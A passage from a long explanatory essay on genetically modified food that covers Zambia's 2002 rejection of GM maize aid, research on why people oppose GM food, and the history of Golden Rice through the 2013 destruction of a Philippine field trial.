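Maize kernels are seeds, so a farmer who received whole grain could plant some of it, and the wind would then carry pollen to neighbouring fields. Zambia might no longer be able to assure European buyers that its maize was free of GM material. Milling the grain into flour removes this risk.

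Andrew Natsios, the head of USAID, dismissed the worry that people would plant the maize: "Starving people do not plant seeds. They eat them!" In *Feeding the famine*, the political scientist Zerbe (2004) answers that farmers in Mexico had planted GM maize they received as aid. The ecological danger was probably smaller in southern Africa than in Mexico, where maize originated, because southern Africa, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization pointed out, had no comparable diversity of local maize to lose. But even if a small amount of GM maize did no ecological harm, it could still worry foreign buyers.

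In August 2002 three UN agencies said that the food was unlikely to endanger health and suggested milling it to address the other concerns. The United States refused to send only milled maize. Its officials said that milling in the United States would double the cost of the aid and delay it, and that agreeing to mill everything could lead people to think whole maize was unsafe. The WFP estimated that milling in South Africa could add as much as $80 a tonne. Flour also kept for only three months, compared with twelve for whole grain.

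South Africa eventually agreed to mill the American maize. Malawi, Mozambique, Zimbabwe and Lesotho asked for milling but enforced it with varying strictness. Malawi insisted on it only once the planting season had begun. Swaziland accepted whole grain. The arguments still caused delays, and at one point more than 80,000 tonnes meant for Zimbabwe sat in foreign ports awaiting permits. Milling had one unexpected benefit, as it let the WFP add vitamins and minerals to the flour.

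### Why Zambia refused even milled maize

The fear of contaminated fields explains why Zambia objected to whole grain, but not why it also refused flour, which cannot be planted and which its neighbours accepted.

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* that rich Europeans have pushed their distaste for GM food on Africa, which needs better crops. He thinks trade played a large part in Zambia's decision. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture summarising his account, British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a vegetable exporter in Lusaka, and warned that its sales of organic baby corn would be at risk if Zambia let in food aid containing GM maize. Agriflora and other exporters then asked Mwanawasa to refuse the aid. Milling the maize would not have satisfied the supermarkets if they objected to any GM maize entering the country.

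This is a plausible motive for the exporters, but it is less clear that it decided the matter for the government. Agricultural exports earned only $66 million in 2002, about 7 percent of Zambia's merchandise exports, and Zimbabwe accepted the flour despite its own close ties to European markets. The EU also said publicly that accepting the aid would not endanger future trade, though exporters had good reason to take calls from European supermarkets more seriously, because the supermarkets had already gone further than the law required.

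*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* (2021) blames campaigners directly, arguing that environmental groups misled the leaders of Zambia and Zimbabwe. There was certainly European influence, but not all of it came from campaigners. Coghlan's *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (2003) cites a Zambian scientist who said that doubts voiced by the British Medical Association were the main reason for the refusal. According to GMWatch's *GM vultures feed off Africa* (2005), however, the scientist was visiting Europe on a trip organised by lobby groups that the biotechnology industry funded. This is a reason to treat his account with caution, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

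Three Zambian state scientific bodies also independently recommended refusal, according to GMWatch's *The real story behind the food crisis in Zambia* (2003). The Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reported that more than 140 African representatives and organisations from 26 countries backed Zambia's position. George Monbiot, a prominent British critic of GM crops, wrote in Dawn that President Mwanawasa was wrong to call the food poison, and that he himself would eat GM food rather than starve. Greenpeace, by contrast, called the American offer an ultimatum in *Eat this or die* (2002) and argued that other grain was available.

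Many developing countries had no procedure for approving GM products, and the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in living GM organisms, had not yet come into force. Lewanika said Zambia needed a system of control before it let such organisms in. This was a sensible reason to keep out seed, but a weaker one to reject flour in an emergency, since the government could have relied on the UN's safety advice, as its neighbours did.

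Zerbe blames American policy, arguing that the aid was meant to spread GM crops in Africa and isolate Europe, and had little to do with hunger. American maize exports to the EU had fallen from $305 million in 1995 to $2 million in 2001. The United States insisted on giving its own grain instead of cash, even though Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize. A State Department official said that "beggars can't be choosers", which made it easy for Mwanawasa to present the refusal as a defence of Zambian sovereignty.

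Zerbe's criticism of aid in kind is stronger than his account of American motives. WFP officials said that food bought in the region with cash reached people in one to three months, while donated food took three to five. But the United States had been sending its own grain abroad for nearly fifty years, since long before GM crops existed, and USAID had not expected anyone to object to the maize. The shipments look more like habit than a plan to force GM crops on Africa. The United States was also among the first to give, while the EU did not confirm its contribution to the WFP's regional operation until October.

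Zerbe adds in a footnote that Zambian maize farmers may have influenced the decision because they feared that American grain would arrive at harvest time and lower prices. He says forecasts already predicted a surplus. But Zambian farmers start planting around mid-November, so any forecast available when the government made its final decision was largely a guess.

These accounts probably understate the role of domestic politics. A diplomat told the *Guardian* that the refusal was popular with the urban elite, while the hungry villages that wanted the maize had little political power. Guy Scott, a former agriculture minister, thought the government had "painted itself into a corner". Having called the food poison, Mwanawasa could not easily accept it a month later. Weak regulation and fear for exports best explain why several governments objected to whole grain. Only Zambia rejected the flour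 as well, most likely because of doubts about health and Mwanawasa's public commitment.

### Whether the refusal killed people

Mark Lynas, a British writer who once campaigned against GM crops, said in a 2013 speech that "thousands died" because Mwanawasa believed the lies of Western environmental groups. The speech, which the Breakthrough Institute published as *The Truth About Genetically Modified Food*, cites Paarlberg's book but contains no mortality data. In 2004 Roger Bate, another supporter of GM crops, suggested that "perhaps" 20,000 people had died. GMWatch's *Focus on Africa* objected that he presented no evidence.

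The refusal made it harder to feed people. Zambia turned away 76,000 tonnes, considerably more than the WFP's entire cereal shortfall there from July to December. In a Zambian survey covering August to December, which GAO reproduces, 78 percent of households had cut the number of meals they ate and 58 percent had gone without food for a whole day. The Mail & Guardian reported that private imports also fell short, partly because traders had trouble finding non-GM maize.

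But aid was also late in countries that accepted GM maize. By November the World Food Programme was reaching 45 percent of the people it had planned to feed in Zambia, compared with 40 percent in Mozambique, 35 in Lesotho and 30 in Zimbabwe, according to its evaluation (World Food Programme, 2003). Slow donations, bad roads and a lack of local partners delayed deliveries across the region. The refusal was therefore not the only cause of hunger in Zambia.

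The WFP replaced much of the missing grain by buying food within southern Africa, mostly in South Africa. It had bought 334,000 tonnes there by mid-June 2003. GAO found that food aid and commercial imports had met about 93 percent of the region's cereal gap by the end of March 2003. The cereal gap is the difference between a country's yearly cereal needs and its harvest and stocks. Zambia more than filled its own gap.

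These figures are good evidence against a mass famine, but they don't show that everyone ate. They count grain that arrived at any time in the year, so they can hide a shortage in November that lasted until a delivery in January. In January, rural markets in Zambia were still short of cereals. Analysts also cut their estimate of the regional gap from 4.1 million tonnes to 2.6 million during the crisis, and the smaller gap was easier to fill.

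Surveys of children measure harm more directly. In selected districts of Zambia and three other countries, between 2 and 8 percent of children under five were acutely malnourished in December 2002 and January 2003, except in one Mozambican province, where the rate was higher. In a severe food crisis, the rate would be 10 to 15 percent. The WFP's evaluation concluded that famine was never "a reality" during its operation, but also reported that the share of underweight children in Zambia had risen between 2001 and 2003. The cause of that rise is hard to identify because, according to *Putting It Together*, a paper on AIDS and development, child nutrition in the region deteriorated fastest where HIV was common.

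Neither GAO nor the WFP measured excess deaths in Zambia, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Zambia lacked the technical capacity for repeated nutrition surveys like those in Malawi, and the surveys that did take place could have missed local pockets of starvation. Charles Mushitu of the Zambian Red Cross later said, in a television documentary quoted by GMWatch, "We didn't record a single death arising out of hunger". Mushitu was involved in the relief work, but his statement is weaker evidence than a survey because poor rural families often bury their dead without any official record. At the time, the WFP's director, James Morris, expected to avoid "a serious loss of life" but did not rule out some deaths, according to GMWatch's *No one dying because of GM rejection* (2002).

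The claim that the refusal killed thousands is therefore not based on measured deaths. Some people may have died who would have lived if the government had released the maize, but nobody has shown that anyone did. The best-documented hunger deaths of the crisis happened in Malawi, where the charity ActionAid estimated that at least 500 to 1,000 people died between January and April 2002, before the dispute over the maize. Malawi later accepted the maize.

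### Policy since 2002

Zambia kept its ban after the emergency ended. The maize harvest almost doubled in 2003, which removed much of the pressure to reconsider, and in June 2004 the deputy agriculture minister said the country's position had not changed, according to News24's *Zambia refuses GM foods* (2004). In 2007 Zambia passed a Biosafety Act, creating the legal system for judging GM products that it had lacked during the crisis.

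The crisis also pushed neighbouring governments to seek a common policy. In July 2002 southern African ministers complained that their different rules were obstructing the movement of food. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, a trade bloc that includes Zambia, later adopted a shared policy on biotechnology. *Progress and Challenges for Implementation of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa Policy on Biotechnology and Biosafety* (2015) traces that policy partly to the disputes over food aid.

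Countries in the region have since made different choices about genetically modified crops. Mozambique and South Africa joined a project begun in 2008 to develop drought-tolerant and insect-resistant maize, partly by genetic modification, according to *Evaluating Consumer Perceptions and Safety of Genetically Modified Foods in Africa* (2025). Zambia, Malawi and Zimbabwe joined a separate project to breed drought-tolerant maize conventionally. European demand still affects these choices. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (2022) describes the 2002 refusals as an example of European influence on African policy, with effects that continue today.

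## What people objected to, in public debates, surveys and experiments, 1999 to 2023

Zambia's leaders and its exporters objected to American maize for different reasons. Ordinary people in Europe and the United States also had several reasons for disliking GM food, and researchers disagree about which mattered most. Some argue that people find the food frightening, unnatural or disgusting, and that evidence about safety does little to change this. Others argue that the objections were political, and that many people disliked the companies that controlled the crops, or saw no need for the crops, but talked about risk because regulators would not consider anything else. The answer affects what governments could have done, because better safety studies would not satisfy someone who objects to patents on seed, and patent reform would not satisfy someone who finds the food revolting.

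### Dread, naturalness and disgust

The psychological explanation starts from work by the American psychologist Paul Slovic on how people judge danger. From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues had volunteers rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new they were and whether people faced them by choice. Many of these ratings were correlated, so Slovic could reduce them to two main scales. A hazard scores high for dread if people think it is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, involuntary, or unfair in who gains and who gets hurt. It scores high for unknown risk if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Experts' judgments mostly followed the expected number of deaths, while the public's followed dread.

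In Slovic's 1987 summary in *Science*, DNA technology ranked near the top of the scale for unknown risk. This helps explain why people might fear a food that had harmed nobody, especially once unlabelled soya had made it hard to avoid. It doesn't show that the fear was irrational, since people can reasonably care whether they choose a risk and who profits from it. The dread scale includes both concerns, so it already contains part of the political explanation.

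In 2015 the Belgian philosopher Stefaan Blancke and his colleagues proposed that opposition to GM food appeals to three common intuitions (summarised in Hielscher, Pies and colleagues, *Rationalizing the GMO Debate*, 2016). People tend to think that each species has a fixed inner essence carried in its DNA. They see purpose in nature, so changing a plant's genes seems to violate a beneficial order. And they feel disgust at food that seems contaminated. In an American survey that Blancke cites, fewer than half the respondents rejected the idea that a tomato with a fish gene would taste of fish. A word like "Frankenfood" appeals to all three without any claim about toxicity.

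A European survey in 2010 offers some evidence that naturalness mattered to people. According to Ichim, 55 percent of respondents supported apples that scientists had modified with genes from other apples, and 33 percent supported apples modified with genes from other species, although both come from a laboratory. But respondents also thought the apples with apple genes were safer and more useful, so the difference may not be due to naturalness alone.

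### Absolute opposition and the dispute over it

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, tested whether opponents cared about consequences at all. They surveyed American adults who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Respondents said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After the researchers dropped 56 people who gave contradictory answers, 515 of the remaining 803 (64 percent) were opponents. Of these opponents, 366 (71 percent) agreed with the statement about prohibition. The researchers called them moral absolutists, and they made up 46 percent of the 803.

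Respondents also imagined people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents better than anger did. When the same people were asked about fishing that kills dolphins, anger was the better predictor. Scott and her colleagues concluded that many opponents would not respond to arguments about risks and benefits.

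Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. They pointed out that most people would say child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but only because they are thinking of the harm to children. Someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may likewise be unable to imagine a version with minor risks. In their analysis, perceived risk predicted absolutists' support for restrictions 30 times better than disgust did. It also predicted absolutists' views somewhat better than those of non-absolutists, the opposite of what one would expect if absolutists ignored consequences.

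Scott's team answered that they had said only that absolutists refused to weigh harm against benefits, not that they saw no harm. They also rejected Gray and Schein's statistics. People who feel disgust tend to see more risk, and Gray and Schein had attributed nearly all of this overlap to risk. When Scott's team divided the overlap between the two, risk accounted for 30 percent of the variation in support for restrictions across the whole sample, and disgust for 8 percent.

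Even on these figures, perceived risk matters more than disgust. The surveys cannot show whether disgust leads people to believe in a danger or results from that belief. Gray and Schein's objection to the wording is convincing, so 71 percent is an upper limit on the share of opponents whom no evidence could move. The original question also covered animals, which may have raised the total. Many American absolutists probably eat GM maize and soya regularly, as Scott and her colleagues acknowledge, because so many packaged foods contain them.

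The emotion behind these objections may not be disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath*, objected that people use "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike. They had 130 students rate how strongly unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess, provoked specific reactions, including nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out". Weeks later the students gave their views on GM food, nuclear power and stem-cell research in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were easily creeped out were more likely to want absolute restrictions on all three, but a tendency to feel nausea did not independently predict this. This fits Slovic's account of fear of the unknown better than it fits a special horror of tainted food. But the sample was small and came from one university, and in 2018 the two teams were still publishing conflicting evidence.

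For *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (2023), Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof surveyed 636 people in Germany, of whom 76 percent opposed GM plants for food. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of three absolutist statements against GM plants, and supporters with 1.42 of three in favour. The gap persisted when the researchers compared people whose views were equally strong, although only 14 supporters held strong views. Opponents were also less willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five (67 percent, compared with 79 percent of supporters), which suggests that they put somewhat more weight on rules and less on outcomes than supporters did.

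One of the supporters' statements was that GM plants should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Few people can have meant this literally. It seems more likely that many respondents, on both sides, used such statements to show how strongly they felt. The same caution applies to *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), which classed 81 percent of American opponents, 87 percent of German opponents and 93 percent of French opponents as insensitive to consequences.

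### What opponents know and think they know

In 2019 Fernbach, Light and colleagues reported in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* that the strongest opponents also thought they knew the most. In their main study, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and their own understanding of it on seven-point scales. They then answered 15 true-or-false questions about science, five of them on genetics, for a score between −45 and 45. Each extra point of opposition went with a test score 1.35 points lower and a self-rating 0.26 points higher.

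Stronger opponents of genetically modified food tended to know less, but the relationship was weak. The most extreme opponents scored about eight points lower than people with no opposition, on a test with a 90-point range. Opposition accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores, so it is a poor guide to what any particular opponent knows. In later surveys the pattern was clear in the United States but not statistically significant in France or Germany, although a larger European survey found it in 20 of 25 countries. The researchers also found it for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where political loyalties matter more.

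Campaigners disliked the study. In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, written for GMWatch, Robinson (2019) said it seemed to confirm the low opinion that supporters of the technology had of their critics. A test with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms does not measure what someone knows about seed contracts or weedkillers. Fernbach and his colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In a follow-up survey, they asked 537 people for the main reason for opposition, and 73 percent chose food safety or health. Extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to give this reason. Some knowledge of genetics was therefore relevant to the reason most of these people gave.

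In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,051 British adults. People with strongly positive or strongly negative views of genetics were surer than others that they understood it, but only the most positive had the knowledge to justify their confidence. The researchers suggest that a fear can follow logically from a mistaken belief held with confidence. For example, someone who believes that only GM tomatoes contain genes may worry that eating one will transfer those genes to them. An earlier study, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food was safe. The relation between confidence and opposition therefore seems to depend on whether researchers examine the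 extremes or the whole population.

### The focus groups and "GM Nation?"

Survey respondents can choose only from the answers that researchers thought of offering. Between 1998 and 2000, the sociologists Claire Marris and Brian Wynne and their colleagues instead ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for a project funded by the European Commission. Their 2001 report compared what participants said with what officials, scientists and companies believed about the public.

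People in the groups took it for granted that life was risky, although many officials thought the public demanded zero risk. They distrusted authorities who denied being uncertain. Participants treated mad cow disease as typical of how governments and companies behave, while officials blamed it for a loss of trust. Most participants knew little about genetics, but few of their questions required that knowledge. They asked who needed GM crops, who had decided to develop them, who would profit, whether inspectors could enforce the rules and who would pay if something went wrong.

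Wynne argued that institutions treated all such questions as questions about risk and then called the public irrational for getting the risk wrong. The law encouraged this, because a government could ban an approved crop only by pointing to a risk. Ministers who disliked the power of the seed companies, and campaigners who wanted ministers to act, therefore had good reason to talk about resistant insects instead. Focus groups can show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common each one is. The sociologists running these groups had also long criticised the idea that the public was merely ignorant.

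In the summer of 2003, the British government paid for a much larger discussion, a national debate called "GM Nation?". An independent board ran it, with hundreds of local meetings and a questionnaire that about 37,000 people returned. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and over 90 percent thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest. However, they had chosen to take part, and many already felt strongly. A separate survey of the general public that year found 36 percent opposed to GM food, 13 percent in favour and 39 percent neither for nor against.

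The organisers had expected self-selection, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These people met, spent two weeks researching the subject on their own and met again. They became more willing to accept that GM crops might bring medical benefits or help poor countries, but they also became more worried about the risks. This result counts against the view that opposition comes only from ignorance, though a group of 77 is weak evidence that learning generally hardens opinion.

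In a 2004 paper using a 1999 European survey, George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues argued that the public was reluctant more because it saw no benefits than because it perceived risks. Some respondents seemed to weigh risks against benefits. Others asked first whether the product was useful and, if it wasn't, rejected it without giving much thought to the risk, so proof of safety would not address their objection. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, a 2025 review, likewise notes that the first GM foods in Europe mainly benefited producers.

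The American data fit Gaskell's account less well. In Scott's survey, perceived benefits did not predict support for restrictions once the researchers controlled for perceived risk and disgust. But Gaskell was explaining why people rejected the food, and people may have different reasons for wanting a government to restrict a product than for not buying it.

Nawaz and Satterfield (2022) tested the political explanation more directly in *Climate solution or corporate co-optation*, though for gene-edited crops. They asked 1,478 people in the United States and Canada whether they would accept more gene editing in exchange for less pesticide or less damage to biodiversity, and let them refuse the choice altogether. About 29 percent refused the first trade and 24 percent the second. Refusal was more common among people critical of the Green Revolution, the spread from the 1940s of high-yielding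 crops grown with fertiliser and pesticides. Some refusals that look like moral taboos may therefore be objections to industrial farming.

Hostility to large corporations did not predict refusal, perhaps because most respondents shared it. When people refused, the researchers asked them to choose between two reasons, and 64 percent chose the lack of other options while 36 percent chose the lack of information about who owned the technology. Neither reason mentioned disgust or unnaturalness. Because the survey did not measure disgust, it shows that political views matter but not that they matter more than feelings.

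### The 2015 opt-out as a test

A 2015 change in EU law provides a rough test of the political explanation. Directive 2015/412 let governments ban the growing of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic and social effects, as long as their reasons did not contradict the EU's assessment of the crop's environmental risks. If governments had been claiming danger only because the old law required it, many should have welcomed the new power.

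Seventeen of the 28 member states opted out of GM cultivation. Ichim counts the other eleven as still allowing it, but they include Belgium and Britain, where Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland opted out separately. Scott and her colleagues report that only eight countries had banned particular crops under the old rules. The number of governments refusing GM crops therefore roughly doubled when they no longer had to claim the crops were dangerous.

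This supports the political explanation, but less than it might seem to. For the first six months, a government could ask, without giving a reason, that a company's authorisation exclude its territory, and the request took effect unless the company objected. Nearly all the governments that opted out used this route, so the law did not produce a list of their real reasons. They also gave up little by refusing, because farmers could grow only one GM crop commercially in the EU, MON 810 maize, and the corn borer, the pest it resists, was not a serious problem in many countries. And a government's decision is only indirect evidence of what its citizens think.

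The seventeen countries did not ban imports of GM products. This suggests that safety was not their main concern, since a government that thought the maize was poisonous would hardly have kept allowing imports of similar maize for animal feed. But an import ban would also have cut off feed that Europe's livestock farmers needed.

The new law also failed to end the deadlock in Brussels. In 2017 governments could not reach the required majority for or against two new kinds of Bt maize, even though each could now keep the maize off its own land. Some governments that had opted out still voted against letting other countries grow it. Either they believed the maize was harmful, or they thought their voters expected them to oppose it everywhere.

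### What changes people's minds

In an early experiment, published in 2003, Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer gave 1,655 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain various kinds of information about GM beer or yoghurt. None of the messages improved attitudes. People who read them were less likely to choose the GM product than people who had seen only a GM label. The messages seem to have reminded readers of a dislike they already had.

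Scott and her colleagues tried stronger arguments in a pilot study of 355 online workers, including the claim that GM crops could prevent blindness among the poor. Of those who answered the questions about absolutism first, 35 percent were absolutists, compared with 29 percent of those who read the arguments first. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported in a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition did respond to arguments that addressed the moral objection itself.

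Longer teaching has worked better. In 2019 the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres and his colleagues reported that American undergraduates who spent five weeks learning the science behind genetic modification became more positive about GM food, more willing to eat it and less worried about its risks. A course may work better than a leaflet because students learn how the technique works before they are asked to approve of the result. The 77 people in "GM Nation?" had also learned about the subject, but they chose their own reading in a year when much of the press was hostile. However, these students were not much like the general public, and nobody could give the whole public five weeks of lessons.

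Labels are easier to provide. To study the effect of Vermont's short-lived labelling law, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of Vermonters with national surveys from 2014 to 2017, using 7,871 responses in all. After the labels appeared, opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19 percent relative to the rest of the country. The companies that opposed compulsory labels had expected consumers to see them as a warning.

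Both explanations can account for this result. A label gives people back some control over a risk they had not chosen, which on Slovic's theory should reduce dread, and it also answers the political complaint that companies were hiding something. But this was one small state, where opposition had been unusually high and so had more room to fall. *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, a 2025 study, notes by contrast that consumers have tended to value food less when its label says it contains GM ingredients. Shoppers may trust the system more because of labels and still choose food without GM ingredients. An experiment with the words of a former campaigner suggests that opinion can also depend on who is speaking.

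### What each explanation leaves out

Intuitions about essences and contamination presumably change little from year to year, so they cannot explain rapid changes in opinion. In the 15 countries then in the EU, support for GM food fell from 50 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 1999. British shoppers had bought GM tomato paste only a few years earlier. People who reject GM maize also usually accept insulin made by GM bacteria. Ichim argues that worry has since fallen sharply, from 63 percent of Europeans in 2005 to 27 percent in 2019, but the two figures are not comparable. The 2005 survey asked people how worried they were about each risk, while the 2019 survey asked them to pick their main concerns from a list.

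The political explanation does not easily account for what opponents say when they are not addressing regulators. In Fernbach's anonymous survey, opponents could choose social or political concerns as their main reason, but nearly three-quarters chose safety or health. Political motives also do not explain why people who dislike corporate control of seed pay so little attention to conventional varieties, which the same companies patent and sell. Many people sincerely feared harm, even if distrust of the companies and officials had made that harm easier to believe in.

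Neither explanation is much help in understanding people without a firm opinion. In Britain in 2003, they were the largest group in the survey of the general public, four years after the supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

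## Golden Rice, 1999 to 2026

Scott and her colleagues told some of their volunteers that GM crops could prevent blindness among the poor. People who make this argument usually have Golden Rice in mind. Its grains contain beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany first made it in 1999, and supporters of GM crops have long cited its absence from farmers' fields as proof that opposition causes deaths. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, but a court there withdrew the permission in 2024.

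### Vitamin A deficiency and the yellow grain

Children need vitamin A for sight, growth and resistance to infection. A child who gets too little may see poorly in dim light. The surface of the eye can then dry out and ulcerate, which can cause blindness. *From disagreements to dialogue* cites a WHO estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 deficient children went blind each year between 1995 and 2005, and that half of them died within a year. It also says that most of the data are out of date. *Biofortified β-carotene rice improves vitamin A intake* (De Moura, Moursi and colleagues, 2016) gives an older estimate of deaths, 157,000 young children a year.

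Rice provides up to 80 percent of the energy in poor people's diets in parts of Asia, but white rice contains no beta-carotene. The plant makes this pigment in its leaves but not in the starchy part of the grain. That part contains a raw material for it, a molecule called GGPP. According to *Genetic Manipulation for Improved Nutritional Quality in Rice*, it lacks the enzyme that joins two GGPP molecules together. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg took a gene for this enzyme from the daffodil. They added a bacterial gene for another enzyme, which makes lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. The rice's own enzymes turn lycopene into beta-carotene. Conventional breeding could not have done this, because no one had found a rice variety with such pigments in its grain.

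The first version contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram. In 2005 scientists at the Swiss company Syngenta reported that the daffodil enzyme had limited carotenoid production. They replaced it with the maize version and got up to 37 micrograms per gram, most of it beta-carotene. De Moura and colleagues report about 35 micrograms for later plants.

### How much rice a child would need

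A child aged one to three needs about 210 micrograms of vitamin A a day. The amount of rice needed to supply that depends on how much beta-carotene the body needs to make one microgram of the vitamin. De Moura and colleagues used 3.8 micrograms for Golden Rice, based on a small American study of adults, and 12 as a pessimistic alternative.

At the better ratio, the child needs 210 × 3.8 = 798 micrograms of beta-carotene. Cooking destroys about 5 percent, so each gram of the first version supplies 1.52 micrograms. The child would have to eat 798 ÷ 1.52 = 525 grams of dry rice, or about 1.3 kilograms cooked, if cooked rice weighs two and a half times as much as dry. The same calculation for the other cases, treating all the carotenoids as beta-carotene, gives:

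| Rice | Carotenoids per gram of dry rice | Cooked rice a day at 3.8 to 1 | Cooked rice a day at 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.6 µg | 1.3 kg | 4.1 kg |
| Second version, fresh | 35 µg | 60 g | 190 g |
| Second version, half lost in storage | 17.5 µg | 120 g | 380 g |
| Philippine farm harvests, 2022 and 2023 | about 4.5 µg | 470 g | 1.5 kg |

Filipino children of this age eat an average of 78 grams of dry rice a day, or about 195 grams cooked. Children in two rural districts of Bangladesh ate nearly twice as much.

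The last row comes from *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026), which reports averages of 3.45 to 5.45 micrograms in farmers' rice after two months of storage. Storage can destroy up to half the beta-carotene, but even twice these amounts would be far below 35 micrograms. A Filipino child eating the usual amount of this rice would get about 40 percent of the daily vitamin A requirement at the better ratio and 13 percent at the worse one. Zagado and colleagues, some of whom work for the institutes that developed the rice, put the contribution at 30 percent or more.

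In 2001 Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat 3.7 kilograms of dry Golden Rice a day, or about 9 kilograms cooked, to get enough vitamin A. The Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva put the amount at 2.27 kilograms, according to Verma (2013), in *Genetically Modified Plants*. Greenpeace's figure is about right for the first version of the rice if an adult needs 500 micrograms of vitamin A and the conversion ratio is 12 to 1. Even at 3.8 to 1, that adult would need more than a kilogram of dry rice. The criticism was therefore fair in 2001. It did not apply to the rice that Syngenta described in 2005, of which 55 to 170 grams would have been enough, but at 12 to 1 it does apply to the rice that Filipino farmers harvested.

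Still, rice doesn't have to supply all of a person's vitamin A. Verma notes that deficient people typically lack 10 to 50 percent of what they need, so a partial supply could help many of them. De Moura, who worked for HarvestPlus, a programme that promotes nutrient-rich crops, and her colleagues used dietary surveys to simulate the effect of switching to Golden Rice. In the Bangladeshi districts, 93 percent of young children got too little vitamin A. If 70 percent of people switched to rice with only 4 micrograms per gram, that share would fall by about 35 percentage points. The benefit would be smaller in Indonesia and the Philippines, where children eat less rice and get more vitamin A from other food. The simulation used the better ratio, and it predicts vitamin A intake but not how many people would avoid illness.

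### Patents, safety rules and poor yields, 2000 to 2014

Patents explain little of the delay, because Potrykus and Beyer had settled most of the patent problems by 2001. An audit in 2000 found that they had used techniques and materials covered by up to 70 patents. They gave the commercial rights to a company that soon became part of Syngenta, which helped them obtain free licences for humanitarian use. Farmers in poor countries who earn less than $10,000 a year may grow the rice and replant their own seed without paying a fee.

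Meeting the safety rules took longer. The first outdoor trial was in Louisiana in 2004, and Potrykus complained in *Nature* in 2010 that rules written specifically for GM plants had delayed the project by years. Regulators separately approve each "event", which is a single insertion of DNA at a particular place in the plant's chromosomes. Testing an event is expensive, so developers choose one early and breed it into local varieties.

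The project chose a poor event (a particular insertion of new DNA) to develop. By 2014 the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a non-profit research centre in the Philippines, had found in trials that its leading event produced enough beta-carotene in the grain but yielded less on average than the varieties farmers already liked. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that the inserted DNA had landed inside a rice gene involved in moving a growth hormone around the plant, which probably explained the low yields. Their plants were stunted and had pale leaves. By then IRRI had switched to another event, GR2E, and had to repeat much of the breeding and testing.

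### The feeding study in China

In 2008 researchers from Tufts University in Massachusetts and Chinese institutions tested the rice on 68 children aged six to eight in Hunan province. One group ate Golden Rice, another ate spinach, and a third ate beta-carotene in oil. The researchers had grown the rice and spinach in water containing a heavy form of hydrogen, so they could tell which vitamin A in the children's blood came from the test food. Their paper, published in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* in 2012, reported that the body needed 2.3 micrograms of beta-carotene from Golden Rice to make one microgram of vitamin A, compared with 7.5 from spinach.

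Greenpeace drew attention to the study that August, and many parents said nobody had told them that the rice was genetically modified. The Chinese authorities punished three of the scientists. Tufts found no sign that the children were harmed and considered the data valid, but it also found that the researchers had broken ethical rules. It barred the lead scientist, Guangwen Tang, from human research for two years. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers could not prove that a Chinese ethics committee had approved the study or that all the families had given full consent.

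The retraction left the project without its best evidence from children and gave people who already distrusted the scientists a good reason to do so, although it did not show that the measurement was wrong. The remaining direct measurement, the ratio of 3.8 to 1, came from five healthy adults, who may absorb beta-carotene differently from undernourished children.

### The destroyed trial and the laureates' letter

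On 8 August 2013 about 400 protesters broke into a government research station in the Bicol region of the Philippines and tore up a test plot of Golden Rice. Activists in Europe had also targeted test plots. The Bicol plot was one of several at different sites, so its loss did little to slow the work, and the disappointing yields came from the surviving trials. But the attack became a symbol for supporters of the technology.

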